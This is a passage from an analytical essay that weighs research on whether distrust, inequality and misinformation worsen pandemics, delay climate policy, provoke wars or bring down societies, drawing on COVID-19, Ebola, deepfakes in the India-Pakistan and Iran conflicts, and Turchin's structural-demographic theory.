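The results only partly fit the four-link chain, in which distrust does harm by weakening institutions. Ratings of government effectiveness and state fragility did not predict infections or the fatality rate, nor did official scores for pandemic preparedness. Trust may instead have directly affected people's behavior. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people take more precautions if they expect others to do the same. In richer countries, where vaccines were available, higher trust also went with higher vaccination rates.

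### Could something else explain the link?

Bollyky and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot show what caused the differences between countries. They tested each indicator separately, but countries with low interpersonal trust also tend to have unequal incomes and corrupt governments. Corruption predicted more infections too, so it may explain part of the link between low trust and infections. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic began, when a badly handled outbreak could already have made them less trusting.

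Infection numbers are also uncertain. The estimates range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, and they come from a model that fills gaps in official records. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully, so a country that records its deaths more fully can appear to have had a worse pandemic than one that does not.

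Comparing American states removes some of these problems, because they share a national government and had access to the same vaccines. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) found that Arizona's death rate was almost four times Hawaii's, even after adjusting for age and existing illnesses. States with more interpersonal trust had fewer infections and deaths. The governor's party made no clear difference, but states where more people voted for Donald Trump in 2020 did worse. This suggests that the attitudes of ordinary residents mattered, although the low-trust states also tended to have more poverty and less education.

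Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied a group of mainly advanced countries and found fewer deaths where people trusted the government and one another. He found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than trusting societies, although some people had expected them to because they can impose strict rules. This suggests that force does not easily replace cooperation.

More trust does not always help. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* found that people who trust their government may rely on it too much and make less effort themselves. Trust in other people could encourage people to distance to protect others, but could also make them less careful.

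Researchers have found a link between trust and infections both across countries and within one country, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But these findings do not show how much of the 40% would remain if only trust changed.

### Inequality and Covid-19 deaths

The evidence on inequality is less consistent. Income inequality did not significantly predict infections or the fatality rate in the 177-country study. But *Income inequality and pandemics* (Ataguba, Birungi and colleagues, 2023) found that more unequal countries had more excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected.

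The two results conflict less than they seem. Because Bollyky and colleagues tested many indicators, they accepted a result only if it had less than about a 0.2% probability of arising by chance. Ataguba and colleagues used the usual limit of 5%, and their result would have failed the stricter test. In their data, unequal countries had more deaths only after the researchers adjusted for health spending, region and national income group. Within Africa, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

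Ataguba and colleagues also did not adjust for age, which can badly distort such comparisons. Richer countries had more than their share of Covid-19 deaths, but *Covid-19 related excess mortality* shows that they had lower excess mortality once researchers allow for their older populations. Since very unequal countries tend to have young populations, Ataguba and colleagues may have underestimated the harm associated with inequality.

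Estimates of the size of the effect differ greatly. In Ataguba and colleagues' model, a two-point rise in the Gini coefficient is associated with about five more deaths per 100,000 people, or 7% of the average. *COVID-19 and income inequality in OECD countries* (Wildman, 2021) found that a 1% higher Gini coefficient was associated with about 5% more deaths. At that rate, a two-point rise in a country with a coefficient of 30, an increase of almost 7%, would mean roughly a third more deaths.

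Wildman's figures come from early in the pandemic, and the link between inequality and COVID-19 can depend on the period studied. *Association Between Income Inequality and County-Level COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* tracked more than 3,000 American counties. In July and August 2020, a Gini coefficient five points higher was associated with 28% more cases. In November and December it was associated with 15% fewer, and early in 2021 the difference almost disappeared. Perhaps the virus reached unequal places, such as large cities, first.

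Poverty is another possible explanation. A council of experts convened by UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, repeated Ataguba and colleagues' analysis but adjusted for extreme poverty, and inequality still predicted Covid-19 deaths. The council's report, *Breaking the inequality-pandemic cycle* (2025), describes the results as associations and recommends more research into causes.

Many of the reasons COVID-19 harmed poorer people more have nothing to do with trust. In Brazil in mid-2020, people in the poorest fifth were more than twice as likely to have had the virus as people in the richest fifth. Overcrowded homes helped explain why deprived parts of England had more deaths. In the crowded suburbs of Harare, Zimbabwe, people had to leave home to survive, so they could not have obeyed a lockdown however much they trusted the government. Lower vaccination does not explain the whole difference,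 because poorer Swedes were more likely to need intensive care even after researchers accounted for vaccination.

Inequality could therefore make a pandemic worse without first weakening social cohesion. If AI put many people into insecure work and crowded housing, more of them would probably catch the next virus. These mechanisms would not apply if AI made a few shareholders much richer and left everyone else's circumstances unchanged.

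A little evidence links wealth inequality to pandemic deaths. Casey found more deaths in countries where wealth inequality had been rising, but only before new variants appeared in late 2020. UNAIDS cites a study of the pandemic's first months in which income and wealth inequality both predicted more deaths, while confidence in state institutions predicted fewer. Both findings concern early deaths, and early patterns can reverse quickly, as they did in the American counties.

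### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Many people blamed false posts on social media when millions of Americans refused the Covid-19 vaccine. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested this claim in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* by multiplying each story's number of views by its effect on a viewer.

In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get the vaccine. The best predictor of a headline's effect on that intention was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, whether or not the headline was true. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that Facebook users viewed widely in the first three months of 2021. Facebook's own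 data supplied the number of views.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, flagged stories lowered the intention to get the vaccine by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user. Unflagged stories that discouraged vaccination lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

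One *Chicago Tribune* headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that the authorities were investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. Even if each view did only a fifth as much harm as a view of a flagged story, this article would have done more harm than all of them combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

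MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports an estimate that up to 3 million more Americans might have got the vaccine if they had not seen such headlines. This figure is much less certain than the number of views. It depends on the assumptions that headlines affect people scrolling through Facebook as they affect people in a survey, and that the effects of many headlines add up. The second assumption fails for people who have already decided against the vaccine, because another headline cannot put them off again.

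Other experiments suggest that a single falsehood has little effect. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing one piece of true or false information about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

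The Facebook results support Simon and colleagues' argument that producing more falsehoods would have little effect, since the stories flagged by fact-checkers received so few of the views. AI could do more damage by choosing which alarming but accurate stories people see, or by writing headlines to attract as many readers as possible, and fact-checkers would flag little of this.

### A real mistake and an epidemic in Samoa

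True events and falsehoods can also combine to reduce vaccination. In July 2018, two children in Samoa died after nurses accidentally mixed a measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. As *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* recounts, campaigners then used Facebook to discourage vaccination, and measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%. An outbreak the next year caused more than 5,000 cases and killed 83 people in a country of 200,000. At the same rate, about 140,000 people would die in a country with the population of the United States.

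The deaths of the two children would have frightened parents even without the campaign, so nobody can say how many of the 83 people died because of misinformation. But the case shows how much harm a loss of confidence can do when a disease is very contagious and an effective vaccine exists. The outbreak ended after the government arrested some of the campaigners and vaccinated 95% of eligible people.

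### Has misinformation delayed climate policy?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think social media also makes it harder to agree on climate policy. They note that those who damage the climate most have often spread misinformation about it.

ExxonMobil, the oil company, is the best-documented example of a business spreading doubt about climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) found that about 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet, while 81% of its paid newspaper articles on the subject expressed doubt. This shows that the company misled the public, but not how much sooner governments would have acted if it hadn't.

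Politicians also had other reasons to refuse. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Misleading claims may have exaggerated the costs, but a senator could accept all the science and still vote for that resolution out of fear of losing jobs to China.

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode came closer to measuring political delay in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). They compared what companies spent lobbying on a bill to limit American emissions, which failed in 2010, with what each company stood to gain or lose from it. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. But a lobbyist can persuade a senator without false claims, for example with an accurate estimate of job losses or the prospect of a donation, so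 this is better evidence about the influence of wealth than about misinformation.

False beliefs have contributed to opposition to carbon taxes in France, where the government abandoned a rise in fuel tax after the Yellow Vest protests of 2018. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports on a later survey of French people about a carbon tax that would return all the money to citizens in equal payments. Most respondents rejected the tax, overestimated how much they would lose and wrongly thought it would hurt the poor most. Correcting these beliefs could increase support, but opponents tended to dismiss the correct information.

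Someone who distrusts the government may reasonably doubt that it will return the money, and someone struggling to pay for petrol has more to fear if it doesn't. Distrust and inequality could therefore obstruct climate policy even if nobody spread falsehoods about the climate. Misinformation has probably strengthened opposition that would have existed anyway, but none of these studies separates its effect from those of cost, lobbying and distrust.

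### What if a pandemic were much deadlier?

Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 killed about one in 300 people who caught it. A disease that killed one in three might frighten even distrustful people into cooperating. But it might also make them flee infected cities or hide sick relatives, and nurses might stop going to work.

A small difference in cooperation can decide whether an epidemic grows or shrinks. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that people who take precautions infect 80% fewer. If 90% of people take precautions, each infected person infects an average of 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.84 others. If only 75% do, the average is 1.2. Starting from 1,000 new cases per round of infection, the first population would have about 170 after ten rounds, and the second about 6,200. But if fear raised cooperation to 90% in both populations, both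 epidemics would shrink at the same rate despite the difference in trust.

The closest real evidence comes from the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed about two-thirds of the people known to have caught the disease. Even so, many people hesitated to accept a vaccine. In *Perceptions and Rumors About the Ebola Virus Disease Vaccine*, Igwe, Onyeneho and colleagues (2023) surveyed 800 people and found that 67% accepted the vaccine, less than the 80% they thought necessary to protect the population.

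Trust seems to have mattered here too. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* compares two surveys from North Kivu province. In one, 83% of people trusted health workers and 85% were willing to have the vaccine; in the other, about 62% and 63% did. Interviews for *Perceptions of factors influencing Ebola vaccine acceptance* also linked refusal to mistrust of the institutions that supplied the vaccine, though some people complained of practical problems, such as queuing all day in the sun.

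Most people in the worst-affected areas eventually got the Ebola vaccine. But in *Perceptions toward Ebola vaccination and correlates of vaccine uptake*, almost a third of respondents said they had not wanted it when it first became available. *Ebola vaccine uptake and attitudes among healthcare workers in North Kivu* reports that almost a third of eligible health workers also delayed vaccination, and that those who mistrusted the vaccine's source were less likely to accept it when first offered.

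Such a delay could be disastrous in a faster pandemic. If infections doubled every week, a population that waited three weeks to start vaccinating would by then have eight times as many cases. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, which gives health workers more time to change people's minds than they would have with an airborne virus.

Fear also cannot make people cooperate if they think the danger is invented. In *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo*, most people who believed that Ebola was a plot did not seem to see it as a pressing problem, especially if they lived outside the affected areas. The survey in *Psychosocial and Social Security Risks Linked to Vaccine Misinformation in Romania* found a similar division between people who believed false claims about vaccines and people who did not, however severe a pandemic the questions described.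 But the respondents were only imagining a pandemic, and some of the sceptics might change their minds if they saw their neighbours die in a real one.

After decades of war, people in eastern Congo had unusually good reasons to distrust outsiders, so a rich country at peace might respond better. Trust can also recover during an epidemic. Bollyky and colleagues describe how Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day to find people who were ill during the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. They credit this kind of work with helping to end the epidemic in West Africa, although ending it took more than two years.

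## Can false information and internal division lead to war?

False information could help start a war by misleading leaders during a crisis or by making the public demand revenge. Division at home could tempt a leader into a conflict, or convince a rival that the country would not fight back. AI-made fakes spread widely in the wars of 2025 and 2026, but there is no public evidence that one made a government attack another country or escalate a war.

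A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe even if institutions in all other countries worked well. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far away.

### Fakes that mislead leaders

Suppose that two nuclear-armed neighbours, A and B, are already exchanging air strikes. Someone releases a fake recording in which B's army chief orders a nuclear launch. Several things must then go wrong before A launches its own weapons:

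1. A's intelligence analysts fail to recognise the recording as a fake.
2. A's radar and satellites do not contradict it.
3. A's leaders cannot reach B's leaders, or do not believe their denials.
4. A's leaders decide that striking first is safer than waiting.

Suppose the recording has a 20% chance of getting past the analysts, a 5% chance of surviving a comparison with the sensors and a 50% chance of surviving a telephone call to B. If leaders who still believed it struck first 20% of the time, the chance of a nuclear strike would be

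*0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000*

If A's leaders thought they had no time to consult the sensors or call B, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is 40 times as high.

Checks like these mattered in 1983, even though nobody had faked the warning. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that a Soviet early-warning system reported, with its highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing.

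India and Pakistan would have less time, because missiles could cross the border in minutes. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) notes that Pakistan's doctrine permits early use of nuclear weapons against a conventional attack, while India officially promises not to use them first. A fake report of advancing Indian tanks could therefore be dangerous even if it didn't mention nuclear weapons.

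*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) quotes Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, who argues that AI could overload analysts and leave leaders less time to decide. If each suspicious item took ten minutes to check, 100 analysts could check 600 an hour, while someone with AI could produce thousands. Lin imagines crises over Taiwan, between the United States and North Korea, and during a NATO exercise in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Fake videos do not change what a country's own radar detects, so they would be more dangerous for governments that rely on public satellite images and news reports.

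A false story has already provoked a nuclear threat. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to an invented report that Israel had threatened to destroy his country by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the report was fictitious, and the dispute did not escalate.

A direct line between governments is less useful if one of them is lying. In October 2022, Russia's defence minister called his Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose article Drollette introduces, argues that Moscow wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance and protect its troops as they withdrew from part of Kherson. Ukraine invited international inspectors, who found no sign of one.

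### Testing military planners

The most direct test of whether fakes can mislead military staff comes from Reality Defender, a company that sells software to detect them. Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes a late 2025 NATO exercise in which the company took part. Experienced planners received detailed, verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, along with a fabricated news video. The planners repeatedly trusted the video over the reports and ordered military action.

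This suggests that accurate intelligence may not be enough under time pressure. But Rauschenbach does not say how many people took part or describe a comparison group that did not see the video, so some planners might have ordered the attack anyway. People may also take more risks with an imaginary region than with a real one. NATO Allied Command Transformation's account of the wider programme, *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026), highlights other projects and does not mention the result.

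*Hacking Nuclear Stability* used wargames to study a related danger, cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and concluded that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear or uncertainty. Players who trusted their own cyber weapons had more reason to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Those whose systems were vulnerable had more reason to automate decisions or let junior commanders make them. The games did not test fakes, but if the same pattern applies, a fake that makes leaders certain would be more dangerous than many fakes that leave them confused, since confused leaders may wait.

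### Public pressure to escalate

A false report can also cause escalation even when no leader believes it. Suppose a fake video shows soldiers from country B massacring civilians from country A. The video spreads before anyone can disprove it, and crowds in A demand revenge. A's president knows from military reports that the massacre never happened, but fears losing office and orders a larger strike than planned. B's president then faces the same pressure and retaliates.

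The useful checks on this problem are a correction that reaches the public quickly, enough time for anger to fade, and a private line the two governments can use to agree on limits. Better sensors would not solve it, because the president already knows the truth.

Experiments support parts of this sequence. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked members of Israel's parliament to consider an imaginary crisis and randomly varied what they learned about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it.

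People also readily accept false reasons for fighting. Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence* describes a study of 261 manifestos from real conflicts, in which leaders often presented attacks as acts of defence. The researchers showed manifestos to two groups, of 252 and 312 people, and gave them to ChatGPT 2,162 times. Both the people and ChatGPT tended to accept the false accounts, and support for the leaders rose. Leaders used this technique long before AI, so AI may contribute less to it than to the supply of convincing videos.

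Corrections can reduce support for violence, at least between groups inside a country. Political Science Now's *Rumor Has It* summarises experiments in India and Pakistan in which correcting false rumours about a minority made people less supportive of vigilante attacks, even where many people distrust minorities. The exception was the rumour in India that Muslims had killed cows, which has led to real violence. Corrections may therefore fail for the rumours most likely to cause violence. A crisis between countries would also leave less time for corrections to spread.

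### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India attacked on 7 May, and four days of missile strikes, drone attacks and air combat followed.

The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reports that on the first night of the conflict, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. Television programmes discussed it before fact-checkers exposed it. Another deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. RNZ (2025) reports that an AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins also spread widely.

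*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) describes social media in this conflict as a battleground where emotional content could escalate tensions. But angrier posts do not necessarily change military orders, and nobody has publicly traced an order on either side to an AI fake.

The best evidence of public pressure comes from the end of the fighting. Many Indians had followed reports of overwhelming success and could not understand why their government had agreed to stop. Tech Policy Press' *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* describes how people abused India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and his daughter online until he locked his account on X. Senior officers from the two armies had arranged the ceasefire over their direct telephone line, and it took effect despite the public anger. But after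 what happened to Misri, a future government might find peace harder to accept.

### Has an AI fake changed a military decision?

The wars of 2026 produced more and better AI fakes. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that in early March, a BBC journalist thought the new war between Iran and the United States and Israel might already have set a record for viral AI-made images and videos. People also wrongly dismissed real images as fake. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that posts about invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks. Some people may have posted them only for money, since X pays users based on how many people see their posts.

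TechBriefly's *BBC Verify* (2026) reports that a fake satellite image of an American radar site in Qatar was made from a genuine picture of a US naval base in Bahrain. X's chatbot, Grok, also described an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real. Such fakes can mislead the public, but the American military can ask its own radar operators what happened.

Commanders are more vulnerable to fakes that their own officers produce. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) documents Russian sources using AI-generated videos to falsely claim that Russia had captured Ukrainian territory. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) says Russia's military leadership reportedly dismissed an officer who had passed off such videos as evidence of advances.

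*Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) describes the closest known case to an AI fake changing decisions in a war. It reports a Russian war blogger's complaint that distorted reports sent up the chain of command give a false picture of the front, and its headline links the practice to soldiers being sent to slaughter. A general who thinks his troops already hold a village may well send more men towards it. But the evidence that this happened comes mainly from the blogger, and nobody has published an order that relied on a fake video.

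The Russian case also exposes a gap in the usual defence against deepfakes. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in alarm about deepfakes, but its *Government Use of Deepfakes* says they had so far caused no major clashes, mostly because armies protect their communications and chains of command. That protection keeps out an enemy who imitates a general, but does little to stop a colonel from lying through the proper channel.

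Governments also rarely publish the intelligence behind a strike, so a fake could have influenced a decision without anyone outside the government knowing. But if a fake had led to a major attack, the country attacked would have had a strong reason to say so.

### Wars that distract from trouble at home

Leaders in a divided country might start a conflict to unite people behind them, which political scientists call diversionary war. For example, the president of country A might face riots over lost jobs and order a small raid across the border into country B. B would look weak if it ignored the raid, so it would hit back harder, and A's president would then have to either back down and be humiliated or escalate. Escalation might be avoided if generals or legislators in A refused to support the raid, or if B responded with limited force and privately offered A a way out. Nuclear weapons also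 make starting such a conflict much less attractive.

In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Taylor Fravel found that Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 were better explained by disputes over the islands than by unrest at home. Both should be easy cases for the theory that leaders start wars to distract from domestic problems. Argentina's invasion is the usual example, because its military rulers faced protests and a failing economy.

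Statistical studies disagree too. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. A leader in trouble may be too busy to fight abroad, or may fear that a defeat would remove him from office. *Leaders and International Conflict* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) found that leaders who feared a violent removal, which often ends in prison, exile or death, were more likely to fight. Such leaders have less to lose by going to war. *Rivalry and Diversionary Uses of Force* (Mitchell and Prins, 2004) found that economic trouble led to the use of force mainly between long-standing rivals, which always have a dispute to fight over.

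Trouble at home can even encourage peace. Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when it needed its neighbours' help against unrest near its borders.

Leaders may be tempted to start a conflict abroad to distract from problems at home, but the effect of this temptation is hard to measure, partly because rivals can see it coming. If rivals know that a president wants an excuse to fight, they may avoid giving him one, and researchers will find fewer conflicts than the temptation alone would produce. The evidence does not support a general rule that divided countries start wars. If AI caused mass unemployment or political hatred, the danger of war would be greatest where a leader had an old rival abroad and feared a coup at home.

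### When a divided country makes threats

A rival may also attack because it thinks a divided country will not respond. Suppose country A has promised to defend a disputed island against country B, but a false story has led A's two main parties to accuse each other of treason. B concludes that the parties could never agree to fight and seizes the island, but A fights anyway. To prevent this mistake, A could station troops on the island, and leaders of both parties could privately tell B that they would defend it.

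*Patriotism Divided* argues that the United States can no longer assume that the public and the opposition will rally behind the president in a crisis. Politicians will spread misinformation to gain an advantage, and foreign governments will spread their own to deepen the division. This division could make a rival more likely to attack. But it could also make a president less likely to start a war to distract the public, because the president gains less from such a war if the public won't rally.

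Political disagreement within a country does not always weaken its threats. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) that an opposition party has good reason to expose a bluff, so a rival country is more likely to believe a threat that the opposition supports. But if hatred between the parties makes the opposition reject everything the government does, the rival learns nothing when the opposition objects to a particular threat.

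Diplomacy suffers when each government cancels the agreements its predecessor signed. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme under Barack Obama in 2015 and left the agreement under Donald Trump in 2018. A country that expects such a reversal has less reason to give up weapons in return for promises.

### The Doomsday Clock

On 27 January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists connected with the first atomic bombs, moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. This is the closest the Clock has ever been to midnight, which represents catastrophe.

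Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) treats disinformation mainly as an obstacle to preventing disasters. It argues that AI could make false information spread faster and undermine the factual public debate that countries need to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It describes the fighting between India and Pakistan as nuclear brinkmanship but does not blame it on false information. The Bulletin's longer explanation, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), adds that many platforms are moderating less and are reluctant to challenge politicians in power for fear of retaliation, and that governments spread false information themselves.

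The experts separately warn about the rise of nationalistic autocracy, which they think reduces accountability and makes international cooperation harder. This concern is closer to the argument about internal division, but autocracy can grow for many reasons besides inequality and misinformation.

The Clock reflects expert judgement rather than measurement. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets it after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. No formula converts its seconds into a probability. The four-second move also reflected expiring nuclear treaties, climate change and biological dangers, so nobody can say how much of it was due to disinformation. Comparisons between years can also mislead. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many historians consider the closest the world has come to nuclear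 war.

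## Did inequality bring down past societies, and did they recover?

Many societies that collapsed were very unequal, but so were many that lasted for centuries, and historians rarely have enough data to show that inequality caused a collapse. The best-known mathematical model predicts that unequal societies will collapse, but largely because of its assumptions. Most regions eventually recovered from past collapses, though some took centuries and had help from neighbours, which might not be available after a worldwide collapse.

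### Too many people competing for the top

The sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed structural-demographic theory to explain revolutions. Its best-known advocate is Peter Turchin, whose work Bales uses to explain how inequality undermines the social contract. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds over decades until an unpredictable trigger, such as a killing by the police, releases it.

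*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes how pressure builds towards a crisis. Wages stagnate as the population outgrows the economy, while landowners and employers profit from cheap labour. More people become rich, or expect to, but the number of senior posts hardly grows. Turchin calls this "elite overproduction". Rivals for those posts fight one another, and some become radicals. Meanwhile, the rich keep their taxes low, so the state runs short of money and loses public confidence just as it needs both.

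Turchin multiplies three measures to get a Political Stress Indicator:

*political stress = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness*

For the United States, popular distress rises when wages fall relative to output per person, when more people live in cities and when more of the population is in its twenties. Elite competition rises when the elite is larger, when each member has less income and when there are fewer government jobs. State weakness is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

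The formula implies that AI could shift income from workers to the elite and, at first, slightly reduce political stress. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to 50% and nothing else changes. Popular distress rises by 20%. But the elite now divides 50% of national income instead of 40%, so each member is better off and elite competition falls by 20%. Political stress is therefore 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its starting level. However, Turchin assumes that low wages help more people rise into the elite. If the elite then grows by 10%, competition rises by 21%, because there are more rivals and less income for each, and stress ends up 16% above its starting level. An AI boom that enriched a few thousand shareholders would add little to political stress by this route. A boom that left millions of graduates without the careers they expected would fit Turchin's idea better, although the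 formula does not count them directly.

Multiplying the measures also means that a country with no national debt would have a stress level of zero, however poor its workers or bitter its politics.

### Can anyone count the Roman elite?

Turchin and others have applied the theory to about 20 historical crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring. Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, doubts that the ancient data can support this. His *Fireside Friday* post on ACOUP (2021) gives estimates of Roman Italy's population that range from about 5 million to three or four times that. Historians have only one figure for the size of the equestrian class, the top group in the Roman census, and that figure, from 225 BC, may be wrong. They also do not know how rich an average senator was.

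Such errors matter a great deal in a formula like Turchin's. If Italy had 20,000 elite members, they made up 0.4% of a population of 5 million but 0.13% of a population of 15 million. In the American version of the formula, elite competition depends on the square of this share, so a threefold uncertainty about population becomes a ninefold uncertainty about competition. That could easily hide the effect of a real change in the size of the elite.

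Devereaux also objects that individuals matter too much for history to follow general laws. The steppe had been politically divided for some 2,000 years before Chinggis Khan united it, and if he had died as a boy, perhaps nobody else would have. Turchin, in *On testing theories in history*, replies that the idea of elite overproduction has done well in empirical tests, including on modern America, where the data is much better. He continues to look for better evidence about the past, and *Structural-Demographic Theory* lists a 2026 post on using coin hoards to measure instability. People bury money when they feel unsafe, and many hoards survive because the owner never came back. Hoards can show when a society was violent, but not how many people were competing to lead it.

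Turchin's argument is hard to apply to modern America because it is unclear who belongs to the elite. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, argues that Turchin sometimes means people with high incomes and sometimes people with rare positions such as elected office. If the elite means graduates, Mounk sees no sign of a surplus. When he wrote, only about 5% of recent American graduates were unemployed, and recent graduates were no more likely than those three decades earlier to hold jobs that did not need a degree. If it means people with glamorous jobs, he argues, those jobs have always had too many applicants. He accepts that frustrated graduates can destabilise a country that modernises quickly. In 1960, South Korean law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Mounk's figures on American graduates are from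 around 2024, and entry-level hiring has fallen since then, so his conclusion about them is now less certain.

### The forecast for 2020

In 2010, Turchin predicted in *Nature* that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, even though riots and protests had been declining for decades. When Turchin and Korotayev checked the prediction against a database of news reports that ran to 2018, they found that both riots and anti-government demonstrations had become about ten times as common in the United States. Britain, France, Italy and Spain had similar rises.

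Turchin forecast the direction correctly, but it is less clear that his explanation was right. He had no completed models for France, Italy or Spain. The five countries' earlier peaks of unrest came at quite different times, so it would be surprising if slow national pressures had made unrest rise in all of them together. The financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of smartphones could have affected them all at once. A forecast of only "more" or "less" unrest also has a fair chance of being right by luck.

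An increase in protest is also much less severe than a collapse. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not predict how severe a crisis will be. They report on 168 past crises whose outcomes ranged from a palace coup to the destruction of a state. In the French Wars of Religion, for example, more than 3 million people died from violence, famine or disease.

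Hoyer and colleagues examine four societies that avoided the worst outcomes: early Republican Rome, nineteenth-century England, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era, around 1900. Their governments enacted reforms, though some also used repression or relied on their colonies. Such measures may only postpone a crisis. Alexander freed the serfs in 1861, but Russia had a revolution in 1917, and that revolution is another of the theory's standard cases.

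These four cases are useful because most of the others are societies that broke down. To know how dangerous elite competition is, researchers would also need to count the societies that had a lot of it and stayed peaceful.

### A model in which the rich eat everything

*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) models a society with four equations. It adapts a standard model of wolf and rabbit populations, with people as the wolves and natural resources as the rabbits. Unlike wolves, people in the model can store what they take, and an elite controls the store.

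*change in commoners = births − deaths*

*change in elites = births − deaths*

*change in nature = regrowth − extraction by commoners*

*change in stored wealth = extraction − consumption by commoners − consumption by elites*

Only commoners work. They receive a subsistence wage, while each member of the elite receives a fixed multiple of it. When stored wealth runs low, everyone's consumption falls in proportion, and people start to die once theirs drops below subsistence. The table shows some results. The best extraction rate is the one that supports the largest stable population.

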